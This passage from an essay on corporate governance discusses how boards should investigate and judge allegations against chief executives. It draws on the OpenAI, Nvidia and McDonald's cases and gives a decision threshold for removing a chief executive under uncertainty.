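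The old directors might have fared better if they had put specific examples to Altman and recorded his answers. He might have cleared up some of the misunderstandings he later described. If he had not, the board would have had something more concrete to tell employees and investors than that he was "not consistently candid", a grave charge that nobody outside the boardroom could check.

Nvidia's directors also reversed themselves within days. They accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November 2026 and, as Nolan reported, voted unanimously to reinstate him later that month. Neither board had a completed independent inquiry to rely on when it reversed its decision. OpenAI's began only after Altman's return, and Nvidia's was still under way when Huang came back.

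### Handling an unproven allegation

Suppose an engineer at the company that writes flight-control software tells the chair that the chief executive has shown unreleased code to a creditor. The chief executive denies it. The directors don't know who is telling the truth, and a competitor could have the code by the weekend.

The independent directors should hire lawyers to run the inquiry who have done little or no work for the company's management and who report only to the directors. The company's general counsel should not run it, because that person normally reports to the chief executive. The lawyers also need a wide enough brief, as McDonald's found. They should be able to search email, devices and access logs, and to follow up whatever they find. The company should copy those records before anyone questions the chief executive.

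**The standard of proof.** A criminal court convicts only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. A board cannot send anyone to prison, so it can reasonably use the lower standard of civil courts, which ask whether something is more likely than not. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Removing the chief executive is the better choice if

chance the allegation is true > cost of removing an innocent person ÷ (cost of removing an innocent person + cost of keeping a guilty one).

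| Cost of keeping a guilty chief executive, relative to removing an innocent one | Chance of guilt needed for removal |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 67% |
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times as much | 20% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

The board of a safety-critical organisation can impose temporary restrictions on a credible suspicion, but it should require much more evidence before it dismisses anyone. The reasoning above seems to justify dismissing people on very little evidence, which would let anyone with a grudge remove a chief executive by making a sufficiently frightening accusation. Temporary restrictions largely solve this problem, because keeping a chief executive for another month is much less dangerous if they have no access to the code and cannot approve releases alone. The board might then move from the third row of the table to the first, where it can wait for better evidence.

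**Interim leave** is a stronger measure, for cases where the chief executive could pressure witnesses or where narrower restrictions would not contain the danger. The leave should be paid and have an end date, and the board should state that it has reached no conclusion, though many people will assume guilt anyway. A board may also be unable to use leave if it has no credible deputy to run the company.

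**Fairness to both sides.** The chief executive should hear the substance of the allegation and have a chance to answer before the directors decide. The engineer needs protection from retaliation, including by the chief executive's allies. According to the shareholders' complaint, some people at McDonald's feared retaliation for reporting colleagues to human resources. A board known for exposing accusers will receive fewer reports. These aims can conflict, because the chief executive may recognise the engineer from the details. The lawyers can reduce this risk by looking for the same facts in access logs, which they can discuss without mentioning a witness.

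An allegation about a relationship may have no accuser. The other person may have consented to it and may want nothing to do with the inquiry. Investigators should ask that person only about matters that affect the company, such as promotions, gifts or confidential documents. The board should keep that person's name out of its announcements.

For serious crimes, the police can compel evidence that a board cannot, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority accepts that firms will often rely on official findings. But an investigation or trial may take years, so the board still has to decide what access the chief executive keeps in the meantime.

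Many inquiries will end without proof either way. The directors should then say that they could not establish whether the allegation was true. They can still keep safeguards that imply no guilt, such as requiring a second person to approve every software release. Dismissing someone because a suspicion is embarrassing would give future accusers too much power.

### Unequal punishment

Even a board that has the facts may judge them unfairly. The best evidence comes from finance. *When Harry Fired Sally* (2022), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examines what happened to American financial advisers after misconduct. Women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30% less likely to find new ones. Differences in productivity, type of misconduct or risk of repetition did not explain the gap. Men committed misconduct more often and were more likely to repeat it.

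The gap shrank at firms with more women in management. The pattern was similar for men from ethnic minorities, which suggests that managers are more forgiving of people like themselves. The study is about managers who punish misconduct at work, so it doesn't show that boards treat chief executives' private lives the same way, but the risk is plausible. An affair leaves far more room for prejudice than a customer's complaint about a bad investment, because directors have no agreed standard for judging it.

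A chief executive's rank can also distort directors' judgment. Lin writes that directors often move in the same small circles as senior executives and defer to a chief executive who helped them onto the board. They are especially inclined to overlook the behaviour of someone they consider invaluable.

McDonald's had a zero-tolerance policy on sexual harassment when a board committee considered Fairhurst's conduct at the 2018 party. Easterbrook, who was his close friend according to the complaint, recommended letting Fairhurst stay if he gave up half his target bonus for the year, and the committee agreed. The company dismissed both men in November 2019, Fairhurst after a further alleged incident. Both of the court's opinions record that Fairhurst's dismissal was for cause, although its final order describes it as "without cause". The two men's conduct was different, so their dismissal terms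 did not have to match. Letting a friend propose the penalty is harder to defend, as is making an exception to zero tolerance for the person in charge of enforcing it.

Directors can guard against some of this by separating the task of finding the facts from the choice of penalty. The lawyers would describe what happened without discussing the executive's results or value to the company. The board would then check how the company had treated junior staff for similar conduct. If it had dismissed a sales manager for hiding a relationship with a subordinate, the board would need a reason to treat the chief executive differently. The harm to the company from losing the chief executive may be a good enough reason, but the directors should record that as their reason and not pretend that the conduct was less serious.
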